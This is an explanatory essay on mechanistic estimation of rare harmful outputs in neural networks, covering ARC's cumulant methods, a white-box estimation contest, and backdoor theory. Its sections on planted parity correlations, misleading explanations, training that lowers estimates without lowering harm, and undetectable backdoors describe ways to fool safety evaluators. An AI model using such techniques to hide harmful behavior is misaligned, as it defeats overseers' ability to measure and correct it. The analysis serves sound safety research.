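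A warm-up round used networks 8 layers deep and 256 neurons wide. The first scored round kept the same width but increased the depth to 32 layers, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). Its budget was 2.72 × 10¹¹ operations per network, enough to run each one about 65,000 times.

According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling rather than cumulant propagation. The organizers then made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep so that methods like cumulant propagation would be more competitive.

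That change cut the ratio of depth to width from 1/8 to 1/64. If the conjectured formula holds, the error bound at third order falls by a factor of 512. The four-layer networks on which ARC's method beat sampling by 10 to 100 times had the same 1/64 ratio. Even so, AIcrowd expected 16 layers to be deep enough to cause difficulty. Phase 2 submissions closed on October 17, 2026.

The participants' write-ups give a better idea of what happened in Phase 1, though their scores come from the public networks rather than the final re-run. In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, skye_nygaard (2026) ran every network on the same fixed set of evenly spread inputs and scored 4.2 times better than the Monte Carlo reference.

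jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, surveyed the published entries with help from a language model. The survey describes an improved cumulant method that cut the error of the standard third-order version by 77% on 30 test networks. It still had about eight times the error of a fixed set of inputs similar to skye_nygaard's.

Another survey participant gave an estimator the true means and covariances at every layer, which no contestant could have calculated within the budget. That estimator would have placed about fifth. So treating the signals as normally distributed at the last step adds fairly little error, and most of the error probably builds up as approximate covariances pass through 32 layers.

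The contest measures average outputs, and a method that estimates averages very well can still be useless for estimating rare harm. It does show that beating random sampling on accuracy is no evidence that a method has found structure in the weights.

### Rare outputs

In 2024, Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating the probability of rare events in small trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The transformers had one, two or four layers. The rare event was the model ranking one particular unlikely token (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely next token. They defined eight input distributions and chose tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured these probabilities with about four billion runs per distribution, but allowed each method only 65,536 runs.

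The independence-based method splits the model's final internal state into two parts, one along a direction that favors the token and one containing everything else. It treats the two parts as independent and combines the first part from each run with the second part from every run, so 65,536 real runs yield about four billion artificial ones.

Importance sampling draws inputs from an altered distribution in which the rare token comes up more often, then weights each input to correct for the change. An input that is 1,000 times as likely under the altered distribution as under the original gets a weight of 1/1,000.

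Importance sampling beat the independence-based method, and both beat plain sampling. But importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the behavior, or come close enough for the search to improve on them. A trigger such as a particular hash would defeat it, just as it defeats a red team. The independence-based method doesn't need an example of the rare output, so methods of that kind might be worth developing even if they are less accurate.

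In 2026 ARC returned to networks with random weights and got a better result. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* includes a test on networks with four hidden layers of width 256. The researchers replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 if the signal exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is a probability.

Random sampling used about the same amount of arithmetic as the third-order method, enough for 5,695 runs. For probabilities below one in 5,695, sampling does worse than guessing zero. The mechanistic estimate had a relative error under 30% for probabilities around one in 570,000. It beat sampling and three other methods down to probabilities near one in 57 million.

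This is the best evidence so far that a mechanistic method can estimate the probability of events too rare to sample. It doesn't overturn the 2024 result, because the networks have random weights and the event is a single neuron crossing a single threshold. Researchers can also check such an estimate only if they can get the true value another way. Billions of reference runs are enough to check a probability of one in 57 million, but not the 10⁻¹⁸ in the example with three conditions.

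### Why training makes the estimate harder

Cumulant propagation works on wide random networks because the cumulants it drops have little effect on the output. The size of this effect depends on the weights as well as on the cumulants.

Suppose a network has one hidden layer of 10,000 neurons, and its output is a weighted sum of their signals. The output's third-order cumulant is then a sum over all 10¹² ordered triples of neurons, where each term is the triple's cumulant multiplied by the three neurons' weights. If the weights have random signs, positive and negative terms mostly cancel, and a sum of 10¹² terms of similar size is only about a million times the size of one term. If training or an adversary sets the signs of the weights so that all the terms have the same sign, the total can be a million times larger than it is with random signs.

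The same calculation gives larger factors at higher orders, up to 10,000 for pairs of neurons and up to 100 million for groups of four. A fourth-order dependence that makes no difference under random weights could therefore dominate the output under chosen weights, and an estimator that stops at third order would set it to zero. This is why the Alignment Research Center doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work on its two-layer network, where the largest cumulants need not be the low-order ones.

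Adding more orders doesn't solve the problem, since each one multiplies the computation required by roughly the network's width. An estimator would need an explanation of which higher-order cumulants are large, so that it could track those and drop the rest.

For the two-layer network, ARC's partial solution uses a polynomial to approximate the final sum as a function of the inputs. The explanation contains the polynomial's coefficients, and the estimator uses them to calculate the cumulants of the output. With 100 inputs, the table of fourth-degree coefficients has 100 million entries. ARC believes an explanation has room for the tables it needs as long as the hidden layer has more neurons than the number of samples the estimator has to match. It also believes a program could learn the tables while gradient descent trains the second layer.

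Even for this two-layer network with only one trained layer, the estimator must sum an infinite series once it has the coefficients. Unless the hidden layer is extremely large, the estimator needs a fast way to identify which terms are too small to matter, and ARC was still looking for one in 2025. ARC also thought the finished algorithm might be slower than sampling in practice because it would be so complicated.

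An experiment in the May 2026 paper may show the problem starting to appear. The researchers used their estimate to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, adjusting the smaller network's weights to reduce its estimated error. The method worked well but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training with the same amount of arithmetic. One possible reason, according to the paper, is that the guarantees hold only for random networks, and the smaller network stops being random as soon as training begins.

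Hilton, Christiano and Wu acknowledge that good estimates are hard to get for trained networks, even tiny ones. ARC plans to start with an estimate for random weights and adapt it after each training step, but the contest shows that the method for random weights is also unfinished.

### The question for a reviewer

A reviewer judging a harm estimate should ask what kind of networks its accuracy figures come from. "Within 30%" could describe results on random networks with four hidden layers, models from a developer's normal training runs, or models that somebody has deliberately altered. The reviewer should also find out how deep and wide the networks were, how their weights were set, how rare the events were, and whether the figure is an average or the largest error observed.

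If the network under review doesn't belong to that population, the developer needs a separate argument for why the accuracy should carry over. For cumulant propagation as of December 2026, the population is wide, fairly shallow networks with random weights, and it includes no deployed AI system.

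## Testing the estimate against correlations planted to fool it

Unlike random networks, small hand-built circuits can show how an estimator handles a deliberately planted correlation. We can calculate a circuit's true harm rate and compare it with the estimate. A planted correlation among a few dozen signals can make the estimate tens of millions of times too low.

### Three conditions that always hold together

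The detector described earlier outputs 1 only if three conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. Multiplying the three rates gives an estimate of 10⁻¹⁸. If someone builds the network so that the three conditions always hold on the same inputs, the true harm rate is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times the estimate. A test of 10,000 runs would then have a 99% chance of showing no harm, while a billion uses would cause about 1,000 harmful events.

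This trick is crude, and good record-keeping can catch it. If the tester gets the three rates from test runs and records all three conditions on every run, the tester will see them occur together the first time any of them holds. A million runs have a 63% chance of containing such a case. But if the tester measures each condition in a separate test, or calculates the rates from the weights, the tester never compares the three conditions on the same run.

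Tracking covariances helps less than one might expect. Write p for one in a million. Two conditions that always coincide have a covariance of p − p², so covariance propagation estimates that both hold with probability p² + (p − p²) = p, which is exactly right. With three conditions, the same rules give

3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹².

That estimate is three million times the product of the rates, but still about 330,000 times too low. The rest of the true rate comes from the third-order cumulant of the three conditions, which is nearly as large as p. An estimator that tracks this cumulant returns exactly 10⁻⁶. The adversary can then add a fourth condition that coincides with the other three, and the third-order estimate drops to about 7 × 10⁻¹² even though the true rate is still 10⁻⁶.

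Christiano and colleagues derived the covariance rule by treating any three signals as jointly normal, partly because a normal distribution assumes as little as possible beyond the means and covariances. This is a sensible default for signals nobody has tampered with, but it badly misdescribes three signals that are all 0 on 999,999 inputs in a million and all 1 on the remaining input.

### Thirty-one signals made from five bits

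A smarter adversary can plant a correlation that leaves every covariance at zero. The smallest example uses two random bits, a and b, and three signals.

| a | b | Signal 1: a is 0 | Signal 2: b is 0 | Signal 3: a equals b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each signal equals 1 in half of the rows, and any two are independent. Multiplying the three rates gives 1/8, but all three signals equal 1 in 1/4 of the rows.

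With five random bits, the same construction makes 31 signals, one for each nonempty subset of the bits. A signal is 1 when its subset contains an even number of ones, and the detector outputs 1 when all 31 signals are 1. Any two signals are still independent, because at least one bit belongs to only one of their two subsets. Flipping that bit flips one signal but not the other, so whatever value one signal has, the other is 1 exactly half the time.

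Covariance propagation therefore makes no correction. It multiplies 31 factors of 1/2 and returns 2⁻³¹, about one in two billion. But all 31 signals are 1 whenever all five bits are 0, which happens on one input in 32, so the estimate is too low by a factor of 2²⁶, about 67 million.

#### The most that pairwise independence allows

No other set of 31 pairwise independent fair signals could fool the estimator more badly. The proof takes a few lines. Let S be the number of signals, out of n, that equal 1. Its mean is n/2. Each signal has variance 1/4, and variances add when signals are pairwise independent, so the variance of S is n/4. Cantelli's inequality limits how often any quantity can exceed its mean by a or more:

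P(S ≥ mean + a) ≤ variance / (variance + a²).

If all n signals are 1, then S = n, which is n/2 above the mean. Setting a = n/2 gives

P(all n signals are 1) ≤ (n/4) / (n/4 + n²/4) = 1/(n + 1).

For n = 31 the limit is 1/32, and the parity circuit reaches it. *Exact expressions for the maximal probability that all k-wise independent bits are 1* (Berend, Ernst and colleagues, 2024) gives the same value, using an exact formula that also covers signals that are not fair.

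The limit is itself a worst-case guarantee. Someone who has proved only that 31 fair signals are pairwise independent can guarantee that all of them coincide on at most one input in 32. The heuristic estimate from the same information is one in two billion. An evaluator who quotes the smaller number assumes there is no larger pattern among the signals, and their only evidence is that they haven't noticed one.

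#### Hiding the circuit from sampling

Testing would reveal a harm rate of one in 32 within an afternoon. The adversary can make the harm harder to find by also requiring 20 more fair bits, independent of the first five and of each other, to equal 1. This reduces both the true rate and the estimate by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million.

| | Three coincident conditions | Parity circuit | Parity circuit with 20 extra bits |
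|---|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 10⁻⁶ | 1/32 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Estimate from means only | 10⁻¹⁸ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Estimate with covariances | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Chance that 10,000 runs show no harm | 99% | Practically zero | 99.97% |
| Harmful events in a billion uses | 1,000 | 31 million | 30 |

For a service with a billion uses a day, the estimate in the last column predicts one harmful event in about 6,000 years, but the service would have about 30 a day. Even a million test runs would have a 97% chance of producing no harmful events.

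Covariance propagation still meets the matching sampling principle's numerical error condition on this last circuit, because any estimate near zero meets it when the harm is too rare to sample.

### Tracking larger groups of signals

An estimator that tracks third-order cumulants would detect dependence in the parity circuit, because 155 of the 4,495 possible groups of three signals are dependent in the same way as the three signals in the small table. The adversary can respond by using signals that are independent in larger groups.

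Mathematicians call signals k-wise independent if every group of k is fully independent. Computer scientists care about them because an algorithm can often use such signals in place of truly random bits, which are more expensive. Benjamini, Gurel-Gurevich and Peled (2012), in *On K-wise Independent Distributions and Boolean Functions*, proved a limit on how often all of them can be 1. For n fair signals and an even k, the probability is at most

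1 / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k/2)],

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i signals out of n. With k = 2 this is 1/(n + 1) again.

| Signals are independent in groups of | Limit for 31 signals | Limit for 256 signals | Distinct cumulants of that order for 256 signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 257 | 33 thousand |
| 4 | 1 in 497 | 1 in 33 thousand | 183 million |
| 6 | 1 in 4,992 | 1 in 2.8 million | 414 billion |
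| All | 1 in 2.1 billion | 1 in 10⁷⁷ | – |

These limits are close to the true worst case. Peled, Yadin and Yehudayoff (2008) showed in *The Maximal Probability that k-wise Independent Bits are All 1* that for any fixed even k, some set of signals comes within a constant factor of the limit once n is large. The highest possible probability then shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(k/2).

Their proof shows only that such signals exist, but error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to messages so that a receiver can repair mistakes, have long provided explicit ways to construct them. A standard code of length 31 turns ten random bits into 31 signals, any four of which are independent. All 31 signals equal 1 on one input in 1,024. An estimator that ignores correlations above fourth order would put that probability at 2⁻³¹, which is about two million times too low.

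#### What the extra orders cost

The number of cumulants grows roughly as nᵏ, while the limit on the harm rate shrinks only as 1/n^(k/2). An estimator therefore has to track about N² cumulants to bring the limit down to one in N. Random sampling needs only a few times N runs to produce an event that rare.

For a layer of 256 neurons, ignoring constant factors, the factorized method of *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* takes as much compute at fourth order as 65,536 runs. That many runs would contain, on average, two cases of a coincidence that occurs once in 33,000 runs. At sixth order, the same scaling gives the compute of about four billion runs, which would contain roughly 1,500 cases of the worst coincidence that sixth-order tracking could miss. So tracking every cumulant up to some order is a poor defense against this type of circuit.

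It does have an advantage over sampling in that its results can be combined. Suppose an evaluator has proved that any four of the 31 signals are independent and that the 20 extra bits are independent of the signals. The harm rate is then at most 2⁻²⁰ × 1/497, or about 2 in a billion. Confirming a rate that low by sampling would take billions of runs.

#### Rare conditions

Testing with fair signals makes the estimator look better than it should, because dangerous conditions are usually rare. The earlier detector has 20 directions, each "too large" one time in a hundred, so multiplying gives an estimate of 10⁻⁴⁰ for all 20 at once. If the directions are only known to be pairwise independent, the true rate can be as high as 10⁻⁴, the rate at which any two are too large together. Berend and colleagues show that this bound can be reached. Some set of 20 pairwise independent conditions all hold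 together on one input in 10,000, which is 10³⁶ times the estimate.

In general, n conditions that each hold with probability p and are independent in groups of k can all hold at once with probability pᵏ, provided that p is at most 1/(n − k + 1). For the 20 directions, independence in groups of six would guarantee that all 20 coincide at a rate of 10⁻¹² or lower. The 38,760 such groups are few enough to check. But the evaluator would have to use the network's structure to prove that each group is independent, since no feasible test can measure a rate of one in a trillion.

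#### Detectors that do more than check a list

All of these limits are for a detector that fires when every signal is 1. The estimate can be far worse for other detectors. Benjamini and colleagues describe a set of bits where all but the last are random and the last is set to make the total number of ones even. With 31 bits, every group of 30 is fully independent. A detector that fires when the total is even would always fire, but an estimate based only on groups of 30 or fewer bits would give a chance of one half.

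Forty separate sets of this kind would bring the estimate for an event that always happens down to 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. The adversary could again add independent random bits to hide the event from sampling. No order below 31 protects against a detector of this type.

### A short explanation repairs the estimate

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a good reply to the parity circuit. Its estimators are supposed to receive an explanation, and this circuit has a very short one. Five of the 31 signals each check a single bit. If those five are all 1, every bit is 0, so the other 26 signals must be 1 too. In linear algebra terms, the 31 conditions have rank five. An estimator given this explanation multiplies five factors of 1/2 instead of 31 and returns 1/32, the exact answer.

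Christiano and colleagues want an estimator to behave this way. In their example, a circuit outputs 1 only if k apparently unrelated fair signals are all 1, so the estimate starts at 2⁻ᵏ. If an argument shows that two of the signals are almost always equal, the estimate should double. Each of the 26 redundant signals in the parity circuit contributes one such doubling, which together raise the estimate from 2⁻³¹ to 2⁻⁵. An explanation that covers only 16 of the redundant signals leaves the estimate 1,024 times too low.

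The whole structure fits in a 155-bit table, with five yes-or-no entries for each of the 31 signals to show which bits it uses. A computer can find the table's rank almost instantly, and could easily handle a table thousands of times larger. The circuit is therefore not a counterexample to the mainline version of the matching sampling principle, which requires only that a suitable explanation exist. A counterexample would need a large correlation with no explanation of reasonable length.

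An adversary may be unable to plant a correlation that has no explanation, since a description of how it was planted is itself a candidate explanation. Christiano and colleagues conjecture more generally that mathematical regularities never hold by sheer coincidence, and that some argument could always lead a suitable estimator to treat them as plausible. They have no such estimator. Their evidence for the conjecture is that mathematicians seem to find an informal explanation for most of the well-studied patterns they notice, even when they can't find a proof.

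So the dispute is mainly over whether the evaluator can find the explanation. The table of subsets makes the parity circuit transparent, but a neural network comes with weights instead of such a table, and an adversary can spread the 31 checks over many layers, mix them with useful computations, or encrypt them. Whether the evaluator can recover the structure by searching the weights depends on how computationally hard the search is, and may also depend on whether the evaluator has a record of training.

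### Errors found by search

An adversary need not understand the estimator to exploit it. Producing many models and keeping one with a misleading estimate may be enough.

Suppose all the candidates have the same true harm rate and the estimator's errors, measured in powers of ten, follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A typical estimate is then too high or too low by a factor of about ten. Among a million models, the largest error on the low side will be about 4.9 standard deviations, which makes the worst estimate too low by a factor of 70,000 to 80,000. The largest such error is about 3.2 standard deviations among 1,000 models and about 6 among a billion.

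A developer can do this with good intentions, by training many models and releasing the one with the lowest estimate. In practice, the models' true rates will differ, as well as the errors in their estimates. If the true rates vary as much as the errors do, and independently of them, the lowest of a million estimates will be about 6.9 powers of ten below the average. Half of those powers of ten come from a lower true rate and half from error, so the chosen model is about 2,700 times safer than a typical one, but its estimate is also about 2,700 times too low. Choosing that model is sensible, but the developer can't quote its estimate as its true rate.

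Both calculations depend heavily on the assumption that errors are normally distributed. Without it, the mean squared error would allow one model in a million to have errors of 1,000 standard deviations, rather than 4.9. Under the same assumption, the parity circuit's error of 2²⁶, or 7.8 powers of ten, should occur in only about one model in 400 trillion. Random search would almost never find the circuit, but a person can write it down in a few lines. A developer therefore can't use the spread of errors measured on ordinary models to bound the error on a model that someone designed.

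Training is also a much better search than trying models at random. Suppose the error is a sum of a million equal terms, and the sign of each depends on a different weight. The worst of a million random models would have an error of about 4.9 standard deviations. Gradient descent adjusts each weight separately, so it could in principle make all the signs match, as in the earlier example with cumulants, and reach 1,000 standard deviations. Real errors won't divide so neatly into terms that each depend on a different weight.

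### Explanations chosen to mislead

Someone can also search over explanations without changing the model. The estimate can then be wrong even if every argument the estimator receives is true.

Suppose a harm score is the sum of 10,000 contributions, each either +1 or −1, and the only way to learn a contribution is to calculate it. The default estimate for each is 0. If exactly half are positive, the true total is 0 and the default estimate is right. But a developer who submits correct calculations of only the 5,000 negative contributions will move the estimate to −5,000. If the signs were random, the total would typically be within about 100 of zero.

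Letting an opponent submit arguments too can fail to correct the estimate, as Christiano and colleagues show. Suppose there are 300 contributions, of which 100 are −2 and 200 are +1, so the true total is again 0. If each side submits its 100 best arguments, the developer lowers the estimate by 200 and the opponent raises it by only 100. The developer wins because each of its arguments moves the estimate twice as far. In an infinite version of the example, the estimate diverges as the debate continues, even though the true sum is finite.

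An estimate can also be impossible because the explanation leaves out a correlation. Suppose three signals X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1. An explanation includes the covariance of X and Y and that of Y and Z, both 0.9, but not that of X and Z. If the estimator sets the missing covariance to zero, it estimates the mean of (X − 2Y + Z)² as −1.2, although a square can't be negative. The covariance of X and Z must be at least 0.62, because both are so strongly correlated with Y. Christiano and colleagues think the right guess is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives a positive estimate, but they don't know how to make such guesses efficiently for larger groups of signals.

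They conclude that an estimate based on untrusted arguments must account for how someone chose those arguments, and that their framework has no way to do this. They hope the problem is limited to badly behaved quantities, such as sums of large terms that mostly cancel. That hope may hold for many quantities in mathematics, but it is less reassuring for a network under adversarial control, because whoever sets the weights can create large terms that cancel.

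### Training a model until its estimate is low

The Alignment Research Center hopes to train models to lower the estimate, including for failures too rare to appear in any sample. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* calls this mechanistic training.

For the detector with three conditions, halving any one of the three rates halves the estimate, and gradient descent can use that signal without any examples of harm. The paper argues that this would produce models that avoid rare dangers far more reliably, including when the world changes and the danger becomes more common.

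Training could lower the estimate without lowering the harm, even without any deception. Suppose that each of the three conditions holds on one input in 1,000, and that all three hold together on one input in a million. The estimate starts at 10⁻⁹, the product of the three rates, but the true rate is 10⁻⁶, so the estimate is 1,000 times too low.

Now suppose that the model does something useful, by the standards of its training, on inputs where all three conditions hold. Training can lower the estimate without hurting performance by removing the cases where a condition holds without the other two. Once those cases are gone, each condition holds on one input in a million, always together with the others. The estimate has fallen from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁸, but the harm rate has not changed. Training has produced the crude circuit with three coincident conditions without anyone planting it.

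Tracking covariances would slow this down but not stop it. If every pair of conditions starts out independent, the covariance estimate also starts at 10⁻⁹, and it ends at 3 × 10⁻¹². Training might have more trouble finding something like the parity circuit. Changing a single bit flips the result of a parity check, so a half-built check may give gradient descent no improvement to follow. But any weakness in the estimator would be enough, and many are probably easier for training to find.

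Mechanistic training can still be useful, because pushing down even an inaccurate estimate could remove a lot of real harm. But the developer should not report the final number as a probability, because training has selected the weights for making that number small. A second estimator that is kept out of training would provide better evidence, but only if its weaknesses differ from the first's. If both ignore third-order cumulants, they will make the same mistake about the three conditions.

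ARC suggests treating the weights as the sum of a structured part, which training selected because it lowers the loss, and a random part, to which the presumption of independence still applies. This is meant to keep the estimator accurate as the weights change. The paper leaves the details to future work.

### Errors the estimator cannot predict

ARC has also asked what it would mean for an estimator to have no exploitable weaknesses. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a good estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it can predict that an estimate is probably too low, it should already have raised that estimate.

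Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of a quantity Y given a set of arguments Π. The simplest version of the principle is that the estimated error is always zero:

G(Y − G(Y | Π) | Π) = 0.

Their running example adds up the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the numbers from 101 to 120. Before any calculation, each digit has an expected value of 4.5, so the estimate for all 20 is 90. Calculating the digit for 101 gives 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5, though there was no reason beforehand to expect a rise rather than a fall. After all 20 calculations, the estimate reaches the true total, 78.

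The paper turns this idea into two conditions. *Iterated estimation* says that if Π′ is part of a larger set of arguments Π, then

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

In words, the best guess about a later, better-informed estimate is the current estimate. *Error orthogonality* says that the error should also be unrelated to the estimate of any other quantity X. For any Π₁ and Π₂ that are parts of Π,

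G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

If this failed, adding some multiple of the estimate for X would improve the estimate for Y.

These are good conditions, but an adversary with information the estimator lacks can get around them. In the parity circuit, the estimator returns 2⁻³¹ without an explanation. Iterated estimation requires that its estimate of what it will return after somebody explains the structure also be 2⁻³¹. The adversary knows that the estimate after the explanation will be 1/32. This is consistent with both conditions, because they only concern what follows from the arguments the estimator has received.

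#### Accuracy over a population

An estimator might satisfy iterated estimation trivially, by treating questions about its own output as a special case. Partly for this reason, Christiano and colleagues also study a condition that an outsider can check, which requires the estimator's error to average zero over a known population of problems.

This is still an average-case guarantee, and an adversary can pass it easily. Imagine a large population of circuits, each with 31 fair signals. In one circuit out of every 2²⁶, the signals are the parity checks, so all 31 equal 1 on one input in 32. In every other circuit, the 31 signals never all equal 1. The average rate over the population is

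2⁻²⁶ × 2⁻⁵ = 2⁻³¹.

An estimator that returns 2⁻³¹ for every circuit therefore has an average error of zero, but the adversary only has to submit the one circuit in 67 million for which the estimate is badly wrong.

A stricter version requires the error to be uncorrelated with a chosen feature of the problem, which the paper calls a predictor. Suppose the predictor is 1 for circuits whose conditions have rank five and 0 for the rest. The average error among the rank-five circuits must then also be zero. Those circuits all have a harm rate of 1/32, so the estimates for them must average 1/32. The estimator would have to detect the parity structure to satisfy this.

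The protection covers only structures that the listed predictors detect. An evaluator who has thought of parity checks can add rank to the list, but the adversary can respond with a structure that the new list misses. Adding predictors can also make the estimate harder to compute. For products of jointly normal variables, one of the simplest cases, Christiano and colleagues prove that computing an accurate estimator that is linear in the predictors is #P-hard, even for a small collection of simple predictors. That makes it at least as hard as counting the solutions to an arbitrary logic puzzle, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. They can efficiently compute approximately accurate estimates under certain assumptions about the predictors, but they leave the general case open.

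## Searching the finished weights for planted behavior

Someone who receives only a finished network may want to know whether anyone tampered with it, whether a particular input would trigger hidden behavior, or how often it will do harm. These are separate problems. A monitor that catches every trigger as it arrives makes a model safe to run even if nobody learns who altered it. An accurate estimate that a model does harm on one input in a trillion doesn't identify those inputs.

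A heuristic estimator is meant to estimate only the rate. But the theory of the other two problems shows how much someone can hide in a network's weights from people with limited computing power.

### How often harm occurs

Boolean satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether any setting of true-or-false variables makes a given formula true. Checking a proposed setting is quick, but finding one can be very hard. Suppose a model does harm exactly when its input is a setting that satisfies a particular formula with n variables. The harm rate on random inputs is then 0 if no such setting exists and at least 2⁻ⁿ if one does.

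An estimator that could always tell 0 from 2⁻ⁿ would therefore solve satisfiability. If it were also efficient, every problem whose answers are quick to check would be quick to solve, which is what P = NP means. So unless P = NP, no efficient estimator can make this distinction for every circuit. It is NP-hard to decide whether even a single-layer network can produce a given output.

An evaluator could also use such an estimator to find the trigger. They could fix the first input bit at 0 and estimate the harm rate over the remaining bits. If the estimate is zero, any harmful input must start with 1. Repeating this for each bit of a 100-bit input would reveal a harmful input after about 100 estimates. For the model described earlier that acts catastrophically on the factors of RSA-2048, the evaluator could factor the number with about a thousand estimates.

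Whether P = NP was still an open question in late November 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had just proved a related algebraic statement, VP ≠ VNP, but it does not settle P versus NP, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). In October, OpenAI had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP about how slow any method for satisfiability must be, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Satisfiability is therefore easier than researchers had long assumed, but it could still be far too hard to solve in practice. A method that took 2^√n steps would violate the hypothesis but still need about 2⁸⁹ steps for a 1,000-character prompt.

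#### Estimates that are good enough

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) accepts that accurate estimation is at least NP-hard. It hopes for estimates that are merely good enough to reveal deliberate harm, and illustrates the idea with formulas such as

(x₁ OR NOT x₃ OR x₄) AND (NOT x₂ OR x₃ OR NOT x₅) AND (x₂ OR NOT x₄ OR x₅).

Each clause in parentheses fails on one of the eight settings of its three variables, so it holds with probability 7/8. Treating the clauses as independent gives a probability of (7/8)³, or about 67%, that all three hold. But no two of these clauses can fail together, so all three hold on exactly 20 of the 32 settings, or 62.5%.

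Noticing structure can change the estimate a lot. Suppose one variable appears in 20 clauses, never with a NOT, and the clauses share no other variables. The default estimate is (7/8)²⁰, about 7%. But all 20 clauses hold whenever that variable is true, so the real figure is just over 50%.

With randomly placed NOTs, the default estimate is exactly right on average. For 100 variables and 500 clauses, it is about 10⁻²⁹, or about 13 satisfying settings out of 2¹⁰⁰. But most random formulas of that size have no satisfying setting, and a few have a great many.

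ARC describes a starker case. Half of the functions in some population always output 0, and the other half output 1 on a single one of N possible inputs. If no efficient method can tell the two kinds apart, the sensible estimate of how often any one of them outputs 1 is 1/(2N), which is too high for half of them and half the true rate for the others. This is an excellent estimate of average harm, but it is worthless as evidence that no input causes harm, because it is the same whether or not a harmful input exists.

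This case also makes estimators hard to design. An estimator that considers only combinations of internal signals that some real input produces has to return 0 here unless it can find the harmful input. An estimator that also allows impossible combinations can return 1/(2N), but a network could make the estimate too low by checking its own signals for consistency. These checks always pass on real inputs. If harm requires 200 of them to pass, and the estimator gives each an independent 10% chance of failing, the estimate will be more than a billion times too low.

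Repairing a model may be harder still. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) proves that it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete to decide whether some defense of limited length can stop every prompt from producing a forbidden output while leaving specified harmless outputs unchanged. This problem is therefore among the hardest of the form "is there a defense that works for every prompt?", and most computer scientists believe that such problems are harder than satisfiability. The result holds even for circuits of threshold gates, which resemble simple neurons. Like the satisfiability argument, it only rules out a method that works in every case.

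### Whether anyone tampered with the model

The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* discusses a 2022 proof that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient inspection of the weights can detect certain kinds of tampering. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that when inspectors can see the weights, this proof covers only networks with one hidden layer. They prove that for one class of deep networks, some tampering is almost impossible to detect in the weights even with unlimited computation.

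Their result is less damaging to harm estimates than it may sound. The weights of honest and tampered networks have nearly the same distribution, and the weights determine the harm rate, so tampering can't make high harm rates noticeably more common. But the person who tampered privately knows which inputs cause misbehavior. An average over ordinary inputs could therefore stay accurate, while a claim about every input would fail as soon as that person used the knowledge. The misbehavior in this case is also fairly mild, since very different inputs produce almost the same output.

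Removing a backdoor may not require detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) defines two ways to remove a backdoor without detection. A global mitigator produces a clean replacement for the whole model, and a local mitigator produces a trustworthy output for one input at a time. The paper shows that both are possible for certain kinds of functions.

Functions that are nearly linear give the simplest example. Suppose f(x + r) should always equal f(x) + f(r), but somebody has changed f on one input in a million. Calculating f(x + r) − f(r) for a random r gives a trustworthy value at x. Each of the two inputs is random on its own, so the chance of hitting a changed one is at most two in a million, even if x itself is the trigger. Nobody knows a comparable rule for language models. The 2022 paper containing the proof also describes a similar defense against its own backdoor. This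 defense averages the model's output over small random changes to the input, but it works only if the model is sufficiently smooth.

### Whether this input is a trigger

Because some tampering is undetectable in the weights, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who can examine both the model and a suspicious input. It models this as a game about functions that output 0 or 1.

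1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an input distribution D and an original function f from an agreed class.
2. A random draw from D determines the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It has to disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A coin flip determines whether the defender receives f with a new random input, or f* with the trigger. The defender can read the function's full description and see its outputs on random inputs from D, and has to say which pair it is.

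Guessing wins half the time. A class is defendable with, say, 99% confidence if a single method wins at least 99% of the time against every attacker.

The attacker must choose f before learning the trigger, or the game could be impossible for the defender to win. Suppose each function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger could choose f to output 1 on the trigger and f* to output 1 on a different, random input. In both cases the defender would receive a function that outputs 1 on a random input, along with an unrelated random input, and so could not tell the two cases apart.

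#### With unlimited computation

The best possible confidence depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label with 0s and 1s in every possible way. The class of functions that output 1 on exactly one input has a VC dimension of 1, because its functions can give any single input either label but can't label two inputs 1 at once. For neural networks, the VC dimension is roughly comparable to the number of weights.

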